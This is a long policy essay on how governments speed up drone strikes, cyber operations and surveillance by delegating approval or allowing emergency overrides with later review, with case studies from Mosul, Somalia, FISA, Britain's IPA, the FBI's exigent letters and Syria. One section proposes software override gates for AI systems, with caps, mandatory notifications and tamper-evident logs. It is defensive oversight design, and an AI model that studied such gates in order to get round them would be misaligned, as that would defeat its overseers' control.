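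The chain also covered only some of the strikes. At the end of June 2012 the military had 16 authorized targets in Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 54 American attacks there over the two years, with at least 293 people killed, 55 of them civilians. The CIA reportedly had its own list and rules, and Obama had approved strikes on unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious. The host government's approval was sometimes a formality as well. Somalia's security minister said the Americans sometimes told his government about a strike only once it was under way.

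### Four changes of rules

Three of the four later sets of rules are public in redacted form: the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which President Biden approved in 2022. The fourth is unpublished, and what is known about it comes mainly from officials who spoke to CBS News and Air Force Times (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*).

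| Rules | Who could approve a strike | Protection for civilians | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The head of the agency, if the other cabinet-level officials all agreed; otherwise the president | Near certainty that no civilian would be hurt | Precision, and respect for law and American values |
| Trump, 2017 | Officers at a level set in each plan; the president approved new target groups | Near certainty, but a plan could include exceptions | The spread of Islamic State and al-Qaeda |
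| Biden, 2022 | The president, for each named target | Near certainty, with exceptions only from the president | Lawfulness, American values and wider security aims |
| Trump, 2025 | Senior commanders, for targets already designated as terrorists | Not published | Slow responses to targets that soon move |

Obama's rules made the standard for strikes stricter but slightly lowered the level of approval required. According to the leaked study, the earlier rules required near certainty that the target was present, but only a low estimate of harm to civilians. Under Obama's rules, the president no longer had to decide on each name if his senior officials were unanimous, although he still had to be told, and he kept the decision for American citizens. According to the American Society of International Law, Obama issued the rules in response to calls for more openness. The public saw a redacted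 copy in August 2016, more than three years later.

Trump's 2017 rules kept the "near certainty" standard for civilians, but his administration often made exceptions and accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men, according to officials cited by Middle East Eye. Plans no longer had to distinguish senior terrorists from other fighters. The deadline for a written report also moved from 48 hours after a strike to 14 days after an operation or a whole campaign. Because delegation came with a lower standard and slower reporting, the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

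Biden returned approval to the White House when he took office and formalized the change in 2022. His rules applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023). Commanders could still defend their own troops and partners under attack without asking for approval. In other emergencies, the head of an agency could take a proposal to the president's security advisers for a fast decision. Obama's rules had a similar route for "fleeting" opportunities. Both presidents sent urgent cases upwards, which works if the president is easy to reach and the target stays in place for an hour or two.

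In February 2025, during a visit to Africa Command, the US military headquarters for operations on that continent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the directive that returned authority to approve airstrikes to commanders. They no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* (2025). CBS News could not establish whether the old requirement for two independent forms of intelligence was still in force, or whether other regional commands had received the same directive.

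### Mosul, March 2017

The White House rules did not cover Iraq, which the government counted as a war zone, so commanders there set their own approval levels. In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, the American-led coalition tried to help Iraqi troops faster by letting more of its officers near the front call in air strikes without going through a headquarters in Baghdad. Commanders said the standard for protecting civilians had not changed.

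On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on a building in western Mosul from which two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi soldiers. The building collapsed on the families sheltering inside. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated the strike for US Central Command, reported in May that at least 105 civilians had died and another 36 were unaccounted for. He concluded that the bomb had set off a much larger quantity of explosives placed in the building by Islamic State, and that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops knew about the explosives or the families. Some residents disputed that there had been any explosives. Bad weather had limited aerial surveillance for the two days before the strike.

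Isler did not blame the new approval procedure in his published findings. A general in Baghdad would have had the same gap in the video. He might have asked when anyone had last watched the building, as Colonel Kim asked what the helicopters were for, but an officer near the front could have asked that too. The fighting had also just moved into the older and more crowded half of the city, so civilian deaths would probably have risen under either procedure. I think Mosul is weak evidence against delegation, and much stronger evidence that an approver at any rank needs to know how old the information is.

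### Strikes in Somalia

Somalia is the best place to look for an effect of the 2025 change. Africa Command counted 16 strikes there in 2022, 18 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025 (Sampson, 2026, *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*). The process in the leaked study handled 24 proposals. A similar process could hardly have handled 124 strikes in a year unless each approval covered several.

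But the war in Somalia had also changed. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, gives a slightly higher count of 132 strikes for 2025. At least 77 of them hit the local branch of Islamic State, mostly in support of an offensive by troops from Puntland, a region in the north. About 54 hit al-Shabaab, the country's main jihadist group, which is still over five times the total for 2024. Al-Shabaab was also retaking territory, which gave commanders more targets.

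Two other facts suggest that the approval rules explain only part of the rise. Trump personally ordered the first strikes, on 1 February 2025, before Hegseth signed the directive. Some later strikes defended Somali partner forces, a type of strike that regional commanders could already approve under Biden.

The pace has since fallen without any reported tightening of the rules. Africa Command had carried out 49 strikes by the start of April 2026, about 16 a month. *US Launches Two More Airstrikes in Somalia, Bringing 2026 Total to 90* (DeCamp, 2026) reports a total of 90 by 25 October, which is about six a month since April. Delegated authority lets commanders strike more often, but how often they do depends on the war and on what the president wants.

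The effect on civilians is much harder to measure. Africa Command assessed that its first 14 strikes of 2025 killed about 76 fighters and no civilians, according to New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025). The Long War Journal found that the command has since stopped including casualty assessments in its announcements. Common Dreams' *At Least 12 Somali Civilians—Including 8 Children—Killed* reports that in November 2025 local sources blamed American strikes for the deaths of 12 civilians, eight of them children.

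Official counts were unreliable even when the command published them. In April 2018, under Trump's first set of looser rules, the command announced that a strike had killed five terrorists and no civilians. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes the investigation file, in which a "survivor running away from vehicle" turned out to be a woman and her four-year-old child. New America estimates that 219 strikes during Trump's first term killed between 6 and 31 civilians, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Nobody can calculate whether strikes have become more dangerous to civilians since 2025, because the estimate for the earlier period is so wide and there is almost no official data for the later one.

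### Commanders and their critics

Military leaders told the Trump administration that Biden's White House was too involved in approving strikes, and that slow answers let targets get away. This is plausible, since a target travelling by car may leave before officials in Washington reach a decision. But the official who relayed the complaint to Air Force Times did not say how many targets had escaped. Commanders can also argue that they know the area better. An officer who has watched a village for weeks may notice that a gathering is a wedding, which a cabinet secretary reading a two-page summary could miss.

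Critics worry more about the other safeguards that tend to be dropped when senior approval is no longer required. A defense official who described the 2025 change to CBS News acknowledged that a lower threshold and a wider choice of targets raise the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths, though he expected faster damage to terrorist groups.

Letting commanders approve strikes may weaken legal review. Under Obama's and Biden's rules, lawyers from the agency proposing a strike had to consult the National Security Council's legal adviser, and usually lawyers from other departments. When a commander approves the strike, the review may fall to lawyers inside the military. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in the same month that he signed the directive. He said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", and that he was looking for the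 best lawyers to advise on lawful orders. The dismissals give other military lawyers a reason to keep quiet about legal concerns, whatever the written rules require.

Delegation also makes responsibility less clear. Obama said of his strikes that "ultimately I'm responsible for the process". A president who delegates can take credit for successes and blame a colonel for mistakes, as Iran's government blamed the operator who shot down Flight 752.

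Senior approval does not guarantee care, though. At least 55 civilians died in Yemen while the centralized process of 2011 and 2012 was in place, and Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer, asked The Intercept whether the "near certainty" standard was really being imposed. Officials have still tended to move approval upwards after civilians die. In August 2010, after civilian deaths in Pakistan, the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, announced that he would approve every drone strike there himself, according to PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List*.

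### Cyber operations

Until 2018, offensive cyber operations by the American military generally needed the president's approval. DefenseScoop's *Are DOD’s rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* explains that officials treated such operations rather like nuclear weapons because they feared escalation and unintended damage. Other departments could object, and the military carried out very few operations.

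In 2018 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. It let the defense secretary approve cyber operations and put the Pentagon, rather than the National Security Council, in charge of consulting other departments. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of US Cyber Command, told senators in April 2025 that the memorandum had increased the military's ability to carry out cyber operations "tenfold".

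That is a large increase from a very low base. Congress helped in the same year by classing cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which removed a legal obstacle, and by authorizing responses to attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Experts told DefenseScoop that the main limit was unclear authority before 2018 and a shortage of trained people afterwards.

The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, reportedly to give the State Department more say. In a statement published by WisPolitics, Representative Mike Gallagher objected to extra oversight once an operation was under way, and said nobody could believe that "more speed bumps help". Mark Montgomery, who had run a congressional commission on cyber policy, warned that an overcorrection would become visible only when an operation failed. Too little oversight may likewise go unnoticed until an operation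 damages a hospital. NSPM-13 evidently survived the review in some form, since Hartman was still praising it in 2025.

Operators continued to complain about delay. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that if Cyber Command wanted to consult other departments at night or on a weekend, it might have to choose between breaking the framework and waiting until people were back at work. An official who works 40 hours a week is at his desk 24% of the time, so a check that depends on him cannot be done the other 76%. A department could fix that with a duty rota of about five people and keep its say in the decision.

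Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer with 20 years in cyber operations, makes the most detailed case for delegation in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026). He describes a Friday afternoon call about a kidnapped American aid worker. Her captors were about to move her, and a rescue team needed her location within 30 minutes. Neslony wants operators to have authority approved in advance, like the specialists who call in air strikes for ground troops within limits set by their commanders.

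Yet changing the approval process is only the third of his three remedies, and he puts at least as much blame on tools and training. Most of Cyber Command's about 6,200 operators can use only software that others have built, and when it doesn't fit the target, the operation stalls. By his estimate, only dozens can write new tools during an operation. For everyone else, instant permission to break into an unfamiliar system would be of little use in a 30-minute crisis. He expects AI agents to take over much of the preparation. If they do, approval will account for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the pressure to delegate it will grow.

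Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said at her confirmation hearing in May 2025 that the 2018 authorities needed to be reviewed because attacks were getting faster. In her written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in April 2026, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, she called for AI to reach operators quickly and for commanders to have a wider range of options. However, her complaints about slowness were mainly about how the Pentagon buys technology and develops its people.

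### Private firms

On 12 August 2026, Trump also ordered the creation of a programme in which vetted American companies help the government spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) sets out the terms. Two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the homeland security secretary, must both approve every operation in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

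The programme brings in more people to find targets but keeps approval with two officials, so it is more cautious than the 2025 strike rules. It would usually be too slow for the defenders who have three minutes to stop an intruder from copying files.

Its weakest point may be how it decides who counts as a criminal. The directors can presume a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This saves time, but some hackers work for a state and hide it well, so an operation against a supposed gang could hit a foreign intelligence service. Mayer Brown also finds it unclear whether company staff or government employees would carry out the operations, which matters greatly to whoever must answer for a mistake.

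### Speed gained and control lost

There is fairly good evidence that delegation increases the number of operations, even allowing for the war in Puntland and the new cyber laws, but little evidence that it saves time. Apparently no one has published a figure from any later period to compare with the 79-day average from 2011 and 2012. The evidence for faster operations is therefore what commanders say, and they have an obvious interest in more freedom but are also best placed to know.

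The loss of control is easier to document, and much of it was unnecessary. Commanders can strike faster when they don't have to call Washington, but they save no time by reporting a strike after 14 days instead of two, or by leaving civilian casualties out of the announcement, because both happen after the missile has landed. A lower standard of certainty does save time because crews can stop watching sooner, but choosing that standard means deciding how many mistakes to accept, which has little to do with the rank of the person who approves the strike. Obama's 2013 rules moved one approval down a level while raising the standard, so a government can delegate approval without accepting less certainty.

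## Acting first and seeking approval afterwards

A government can act faster without lowering the rank of the approver by letting the action start before the approver has answered. An emergency override lets an action go ahead without the normal prior approval. With retroactive approval, the competent body decides after the action whether it was justified. Together they remove nearly all of the delay, since nobody waits for an answer, but some unauthorized actions will go ahead, and the reviewer can only stop them partway or repair the damage.

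### The steps of an override

Suppose the intruder who is copying files at three in the morning has reached the tax office's servers. Only the tax office's director may disconnect them, and the director isn't answering the phone. An override might work like this:

1. The official on duty, one of a few people named in advance, declares an emergency and records the reason.
2. The system disconnects the servers and immediately notifies a reviewer.
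3. A clock starts, with 24 hours on it.
4. The reviewer, who doesn't work for the official, decides whether the emergency was real and the action lawful.
5. If the reviewer refuses or the clock runs out, the system reconnects the servers, and the official has to account for the decision.

Without the last step, an official would lose nothing by declaring an emergency every time. The reviewer's silence also has to count as refusal, because otherwise anyone who could keep the reviewer from meeting could get the action approved by default.

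### Emergency surveillance in the United States

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the American government normally needs an order from a special court that sits in secret before it can tap the phones of suspected spies and terrorists inside the country. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize a wiretap without one. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one, so the usual legal standard still applies. The attorney general or a deputy must tell a judge at the time, and the government must apply for an order within seven days.

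The surveillance must end when it has produced the information sought, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If the judge refuses, the government can't use the results in any court or official proceeding. It also can't use what it learned about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. The attorney general, who declared the emergency, is also responsible for assessing whether officials obey these limits.

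Congress has lengthened the deadline twice, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later to seven days. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013), the court normally wants to see a proposed application a week before considering it, but exempts emergencies. An override therefore moves about a week of review from before the surveillance to after it. Finding a judge probably accounts for little of the delay, because at least three of the court's judges must live in the Washington area so that one is always available for emergencies.

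Emergency use rose sharply after the 2001 attacks. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations* reported in March 2003 that Attorney General John Ashcroft had authorized more than 170 emergency searches in about 18 months, compared with 47 by his predecessors over 20 years. The yearly average went from about two to more than 110. There were more real emergencies after the attacks, and the longer deadline had also made the procedure easier to use.

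Two declassified Justice Department reports to Congress cover what happened next: Moschella (2005), on the first half of 2005, and *The Attorney General's Report on Electronic Surveillance and Physical Search* (2007). Both state that the court "approved all of the applications and/or accepted the other pleadings". That wording could cover cases in which the government dropped the surveillance and filed something other than an application. Censors blacked out the number of emergencies in both reports.

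There seems to be no newer public count of emergencies. The government has to tell congressional committees how many it declared and how many the court later approved or denied. The only figure it has to publish is the number of people targeted under court orders and emergencies combined, rounded to the nearest 500, according to the statute's text on Justia. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 257 began as emergencies.

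The court fully denied about 1% of applications, but it changed or cut back another 38%. Its judges can also approve an application but narrow the emergency exception in it. In 2006 the government had permission to record the digits that people press after a call connects, which can include a bank PIN. It wanted standing permission to use those digits in rare cases to prevent an immediate danger of death or serious harm. According to the Department of Justice's 2007 report, most of the judges struck out this clause, and some added a requirement to ask the court first.

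### Urgent warrants in Britain

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a judge called a Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve a warrant before a minister or police chief can issue it. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this a double lock. In urgent cases, the minister or police chief can issue the warrant first but must then tell a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after it was issued to rule on it. If the commissioner refuses approval, the warrant ceases to have effect and the commissioner can order officials to destroy the material they obtained. Anything they did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful. If the commissioner never rules, the warrant expires after five working days.

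Because the deadline is counted in working days, a warrant issued on a Friday evening can run until Wednesday without a ruling, and one issued on the Thursday before Easter can run for a week. The government can also extend the deadline. *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* (2020), the official text as it stood that September, shows it temporarily moved from the third working day to the ninth. The government made this change during the pandemic, when illness could have left too few commissioners to do the work. Still, a deadline for review is a weak safeguard if the people under review can extend it whenever there is a crisis.

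Britain publishes far better figures than the United States. The table's figures come from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) by IPCO, the office that employs the commissioners.

| Type of warrant, 2024 | Issued | Urgent | Urgent share | Refused (urgent or not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of devices | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% | 8 |

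IPCO doesn't report refusals of urgent warrants separately, but even if all nine refusals were of urgent warrants, they would be about 1% of the 829. The commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases across all their powers, and approved most of those once officials had supplied it or revised the application.

The refusal rate may be this low because officials claim urgency only when they have a strong case, knowing that a judge will review it within days. Or commissioners may be reluctant to stop an operation that is already running and may be producing results. IPCO could help settle this by publishing refusal rates for urgent and ordinary warrants side by side. If commissioners refused urgent warrants much less often, even though officials had prepared them in haste, that would suggest they were reluctant to stop running operations.

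### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to apply a similar procedure to war. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not authorized the operation within 60 days, the president must end it, but may take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops safely.

Silence counts as refusal here too, so the law is as strict as FISA on paper, but nobody enforces it. Courts have repeatedly declined to decide lawsuits brought by members of Congress. The original text let a majority in both houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on similar provisions almost certainly made that power unusable. Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto, as President Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. A president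 can therefore continue the operation with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators.

Presidents have also avoided starting the 60-day clock. Only one of the more than 100 reports they have sent Congress cited the clause that starts it. Gerald Ford sent that report in 1975, after the fighting to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez* was over. American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and took part in the Libyan war of 2011 for about seven months, both without specific authorization from Congress.

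President Obama's lawyers argued that the Libyan operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. The Trump administration argued much the same in late 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats, which were largely carried out with drones. On that reading, the more the United States relies on uncrewed weapons, the less often the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit applies.

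The surveillance laws work better than the War Powers Resolution because the government usually has to go back to a judge later. For example, a prosecutor who wants to use a recording in court has to show that it was lawful. Once a president has sent the aircraft, however, he needs nothing more from Congress until the operation's funding runs out. The Resolution does get Congress prompt reports of most operations, which is more than it received before 1973.

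### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest everyday experience with overrides. Their computer systems limit which patient records each employee can open, but a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient whose record they don't have permission to see. Many systems let staff open a record anyway if they give a reason. This is called "breaking the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm.

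Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system where staff used such exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional. Many of the recorded reasons came from a preset list or explained nothing, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. The informative reasons, however, showed which permissions staff should have had in the first place.

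Lillian Røstad developed that point in her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), which drew on logs, workshops, observation and interviews. She accepted that clinicians must be able to bypass access controls in a crisis, but concluded that ordinary permissions should follow the care process. For example, a referral for an X-ray could automatically give the radiologist access. Another Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, simulated a fictional hospital and reached a similar conclusion. It found that checking every override at a large hospital was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent was a very large job, but that tying permissions to treatment decisions would probably reduce the load.

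If staff override the controls 100,000 times a month and an auditor needs five minutes for each, auditing every override would take about 8,300 hours a month, or the work of some 50 people. Auditing a 3% sample would take only 250 hours, but an employee who looked up a neighbour's record ten times would have just a 26% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and the auditor would still have to recognize the entry as misuse.

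These studies all come from Norway, and they don't establish how many of the overrides were improper. Hospitals also have good reason to grant access freely, since wrongly refusing it could kill a patient, while wrongly granting it usually only compromises some privacy. But urgent procedures tend to become routine outside hospitals too. British police and other bodies have been marking more and more of their requests for phone and internet records as "Priority 2", a grade IPCO intends only for urgent operational needs. They overuse the grade even though it only moves requests up the queue, and officials at IPCO still have to approve them in advance.

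### What gives a later review its force

The reviewer needs independent funding and access to information as well as an independent appointment. Britain's commissioners are judges, but the home secretary, who issues many of the warrants they review, also sets their office's budget. That budget fell by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.31 million, while demand for the office's work was rising. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to let the commissioner see certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the government released them only in September 2024. A reviewer should therefore get the record directly from the system that acted, without having to ask the official who gave the order.

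The action also has to lapse automatically. Congress tried to ensure this with the War Powers Resolution, but the resolution relies on a legal duty to stop, which is weaker than a mechanism that ends the action. No outsider can switch off an air campaign, whereas a phone company has a reason to disconnect a wiretap when the order lapses, because the law protects the company from lawsuits only if it acts on a court order or a proper emergency request.

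A remedy undoes some of the harm, for example by destroying recordings or excluding them from trials. It also reduces the temptation to claim an emergency, because the official may lose whatever the action gained.

The official personally loses little from any of this, though, and neither the American nor the British rules described above automatically penalize someone whose emergency claim fails. Suppose an official gains G from an improper override, has probability q of being caught by the reviewer, and loses F if caught. The official has a reason to hold back only if q × F is greater than G. If auditors check 3% of overrides and always recognize misuse, F has to be more than 33 times G. If they check every override and recognize half of the misuse, F has to be only more than twice G. Keeping overrides few enough to review carefully therefore deters misuse better than a harsh penalty that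 is rarely imposed.

Penalties can also discourage officials from overriding a check when they should. An official who could lose their job over an honest mistake might let the intruder finish copying the files. It would be better to punish false statements about the emergency and treat mistakes more gently, perhaps by suspending the official's power to override until the reviewer has finished.

### Acts that a reviewer cannot undo

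Retroactive approval works best when the harm builds up slowly. An ordinary FISA order against an American lasts up to 90 days. If the attorney general starts the same surveillance as an emergency and the judge refuses it on the seventh day, the refusal prevents 83 of the 90 days, or 92% of the intrusion. A refusal on the seventh day cannot undo a drone strike that killed somebody in the first minute. The reviewer can still compensate the family and punish the official, and the prospect of that may deter the next strike.

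Even surveillance is partly irreversible, because officials who delete a recording still remember what they heard. A one-night military raid is over before the president's 48-hour report to Congress is due.

Retroactive approval also fails if the action removes the reviewer. South Korea's president can declare martial law without prior approval, but must notify the National Assembly and lift martial law if a majority of all members demand it. In 2024 this review succeeded only because the troops reached the parliament building late, and President Yoon still took more than three hours after the vote to announce that he would comply.

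An override should therefore never permit force against the bodies that review overrides, including parliament, the courts and election authorities. Troops or drones may have to enter a parliament building to stop a gunman, but the authority to do so should be narrow and granted in advance, on terms parliament has approved.

### Overrides for AI systems

Software could enforce several parts of an override that officials tend to neglect. A gate outside the AI model, like the one Oktenli proposed, could allow a fixed number of overrides and refuse any more. The right number depends on how often real emergencies happen. If they arrive at random and average two a year, a yearly allowance of three would be too small in about 14% of years, and an allowance of five in about 2%.

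Real emergencies tend to cluster, especially in war, and an enemy could stage false ones to exhaust the allowance of overrides. The gate could address both problems by restoring each override once the reviewer approves its use afterwards. Only refused and pending overrides would then count against the limit, so the officials who share the allowance would also have a reason not to waste it. In a war, a quorum of approvers could add more overrides.

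The AI should notify several bodies at the moment it acts, such as a court, a legislative committee and an inspector general. FISA already requires the attorney general to tell a judge at the time, and software can make this step harder to skip. The gate could release the action only after computers at two of the three bodies had returned signed receipts, which would take a fraction of a second at any hour. If the links were down, the override would not work, and the system would have only its pre-delegated authority. This rule will sometimes block a proper action, but it removes the advantage a usurper would gain by cutting the links.

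Reviewers also need to be able to tell whether someone has altered the log, as somebody did at DigiNotar. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An insider who controlled the whole log could still recalculate every code. The system should therefore send the latest code to the outside bodies with each notice, so that they can detect a rewritten log by comparing it with the codes they hold.

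The actions an override permits matter more than how well the override is recorded. Overrides are best suited to reversible first steps that gain time.

| Case | An override could allow | It should not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Network intruder | Disconnecting the servers and preserving their contents | Wiping the servers, or breaking into the foreign computer |
| Armed drones in a city | Moving the drones to a nearby base, or flying unarmed ones to film | Firing |
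| Incoming missile | Nothing extra, because the signed mandate already covers it | Firing at anything outside the mandate |

Even a reversible step can do permanent harm if it lasts too long. Disconnecting the tax office for 24 hours would annoy people, but doing the same to the election commission on the night of the count might decide who governs. The time limit on an unapproved action should therefore depend on how fast the harm grows, with perhaps two hours for the election servers. The limit should be set in hours rather than working days, and the timer should run on the machine itself so that the action lapses even if nobody can reach the machine.

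Automatic lapse is risky because, if the reviewer is unreachable when the two hours run out, the system will reconnect servers that an intruder may still be inside. Spare reviewers reduce this risk in the same way that spare approvers do. The system could also reconnect only what the public needs, such as the page that displays the count.

Time limits written for human investigators may be too long for AI. A team of agents can listen to a few phones in seven days, while an AI could read every message on a national network in that time. IPCO now examines in its inspections how AI may increase the scale, speed or depth of intrusion. An override for AI surveillance should limit the number of people it covers as well as its duration.

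AI could also shorten the review. It can assemble the evidence within seconds of the action, so a judge may be able to rule within hours on a file that used to take lawyers a week to prepare. It could read all 100,000 entries in a hospital's monthly log and pick out the few hundred that need human review. IPCO has begun to explore AI tools for its own work but says it will not let them make its decisions. That limit is sensible, particularly if the same company supplies both the model that acts and the model that checks it, since both might overlook the same mistake.

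## When urgency is used to escape legal oversight

If an emergency lets officials skip a check, they have a reason to claim emergencies that don't exist. Inspectors and journalists have documented such claims at the FBI, in the air war over Syria and in American surveillance after 2001. Most of the people involved were trying to stop terrorists, but they often had more time than they claimed.

### The FBI's exigent letters

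An FBI agent normally needed a subpoena or a national security letter to get a list of someone's phone calls in a terrorism case. A national security letter is a written demand from a senior official, who certifies that the records are relevant to an open investigation. Phone companies could also hand over records voluntarily if somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

FBI staff invented another way to avoid legal oversight, the "exigent letter." One headquarters unit issued at least 722 of them to three phone companies between March 2003 and November 2006, according to a 2010 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Nearly all the letters cited "exigent circumstances" and stated that subpoenas were already with prosecutors, but in most cases nobody had requested one.

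The companies had stationed employees in the unit's office, who sometimes wrote the letters for agents to sign. One employee made a desktop shortcut for writing them. An agent who signed 139 letters said he often signed them after receiving the records. The unit's first permanent chief said "exigent" meant just "rapidly moving events", not a threat to life. Staff used the letters in cases involving bomb threats and kidnappings, but also media leaks and fugitives.

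The FBI's own lawyers could have provided proper authorization fairly quickly. In January 2005 they assigned two attorneys and a paralegal to help the unit, but the attorneys received no requests in the following months. That April, another FBI lawyer offered to complete national security letters in a day or two. Skipping the letters therefore saved perhaps two days, which matters when a bomb is about to go off but not in most investigations. In three major operations, the paperwork that was supposed to follow usually arrived between 20 days and six months after the records.

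Most of the useful speed came from having company staff in the room to supply records electronically. Previously, the FBI had often received printouts and retyped them. The FBI could have kept that improvement and still waited for a signature.

The FBI later reviewed 2,222 phone numbers from the letters and cited a life-threatening emergency as its reason for keeping the records of only 57, or 3%. It fairly objected that this figure understates the emergencies, because reviewers considered that reason only after failing to find another legal basis. A better measure is the share of emergencies among the 461 numbers for which reviewers found no other legal basis. Of these, 57 (12%) passed the emergency test, and the FBI purged the records of the other 404. But the true share of emergencies is unknown, because these 461 were leftover cases and the FBI had kept few notes on why it wanted the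 records.

Caproni (2010), the FBI's general counsel, defended the bureau to Congress in *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, saying that the unit had acted in good faith but misunderstood the law, partly because the FBI had not taught its staff about the existing emergency procedure. She said that about half of the records were lawful for the companies to disclose or related to a clear emergency. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, credited the FBI with serious reforms after his office exposed the practice in 2007. But he said that employees "could not satisfactorily explain" why they had issued letters citing subpoenas they knew nobody had requested. Prosecutors did not charge anyone over the letters.

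As a safeguard, from 10 October 2006 one company's employee stamped each FBI letter requesting records with a declaration that someone was in danger of death or serious injury, and released the records only if the requester initialled it. This evidently did not discourage requests much. FBI staff sent him another 13 letters in the next four weeks, compared with an average of five or six a month before that.

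### Self-defence strikes in Syria

A secret American special operations unit, Task Force 9, directed the ground campaign against Islamic State in Syria. Its strike cell had to follow strict rules for offensive air strikes, which often meant watching a target by drone for hours to look for civilians. Most of these rules did not apply to strikes in self-defence. A New York Times series by Khan (2021) and others reported that the cell began using this exception in early 2017 to strike faster. By late 2018, the task force claimed self-defence for about 80% of its strikes, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. The officer was the only source for that figure and was anonymous, but former members of the task force gave similar accounts.

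Troops under fire may have only seconds, but one former member said the cell also attacked targets 10 or even 100 miles from the front because they might reach it one day. At 50 miles an hour, a vehicle would need 12 minutes to cover 10 miles and two hours to cover 100, so there was usually time for a short check and sometimes for a full one. The classified rules included a warning to commanders not to use self-defence to get around the limits on offensive strikes.

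The best-documented strike took place near the town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. US Central Command said allied Syrian forces had reported that they were under fire and about to be overrun. An officer looked at standard-definition video from a drone, saw no civilians and called in an American jet. The jet dropped one 500-pound bomb, then two 2,000-pound bombs, in a 12-minute attack.

A better drone was filming the same spot for the air operations centre in Qatar. Three people who saw that footage said it showed two or three armed men near a crowd of women and children, and no fighting that would justify the bombs. The task force didn't know about the second drone, and the centre didn't know about the strike. A message to Qatar might have taken a minute. Even if the threat was real, the officer probably had time to send one, but the task force's secrecy kept him from the people who could have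 corrected him.

Central Command said the strike was justified and had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It said it was unclear whether another 60 people killed were civilians. In 2022, a Pentagon review led by General Michael Garrett found that the commander had not broken the laws of war, but it criticized how the military had reported the strike.

The task force's defenders also had a good argument that the ordinary rules were too slow. Early in the campaign, 74% of flights returned without dropping a weapon, and the offensive was stalling. A senior official acknowledged some bad strikes but called them rare, and said commanders removed people who showed poor judgement. But if the rules were too slow, commanders could have changed them openly. Instead, the cell stretched the exception, which kept the strict rules on paper but let it mostly avoid them.

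### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. His officials argued that the surveillance court was too slow for tracking terrorists who kept changing phones.

Bush administration officials said that even FISA's emergency wiretaps were too slow, because lawyers first had to establish that each target met the legal standard. They were right about the delay. But General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, said in 2006 that the trigger for its warrantless surveillance programme was "quicker and a bit softer" than the FISA court's. The softer standard was a separate change that would have needed its own justification even if the court had answered instantly.

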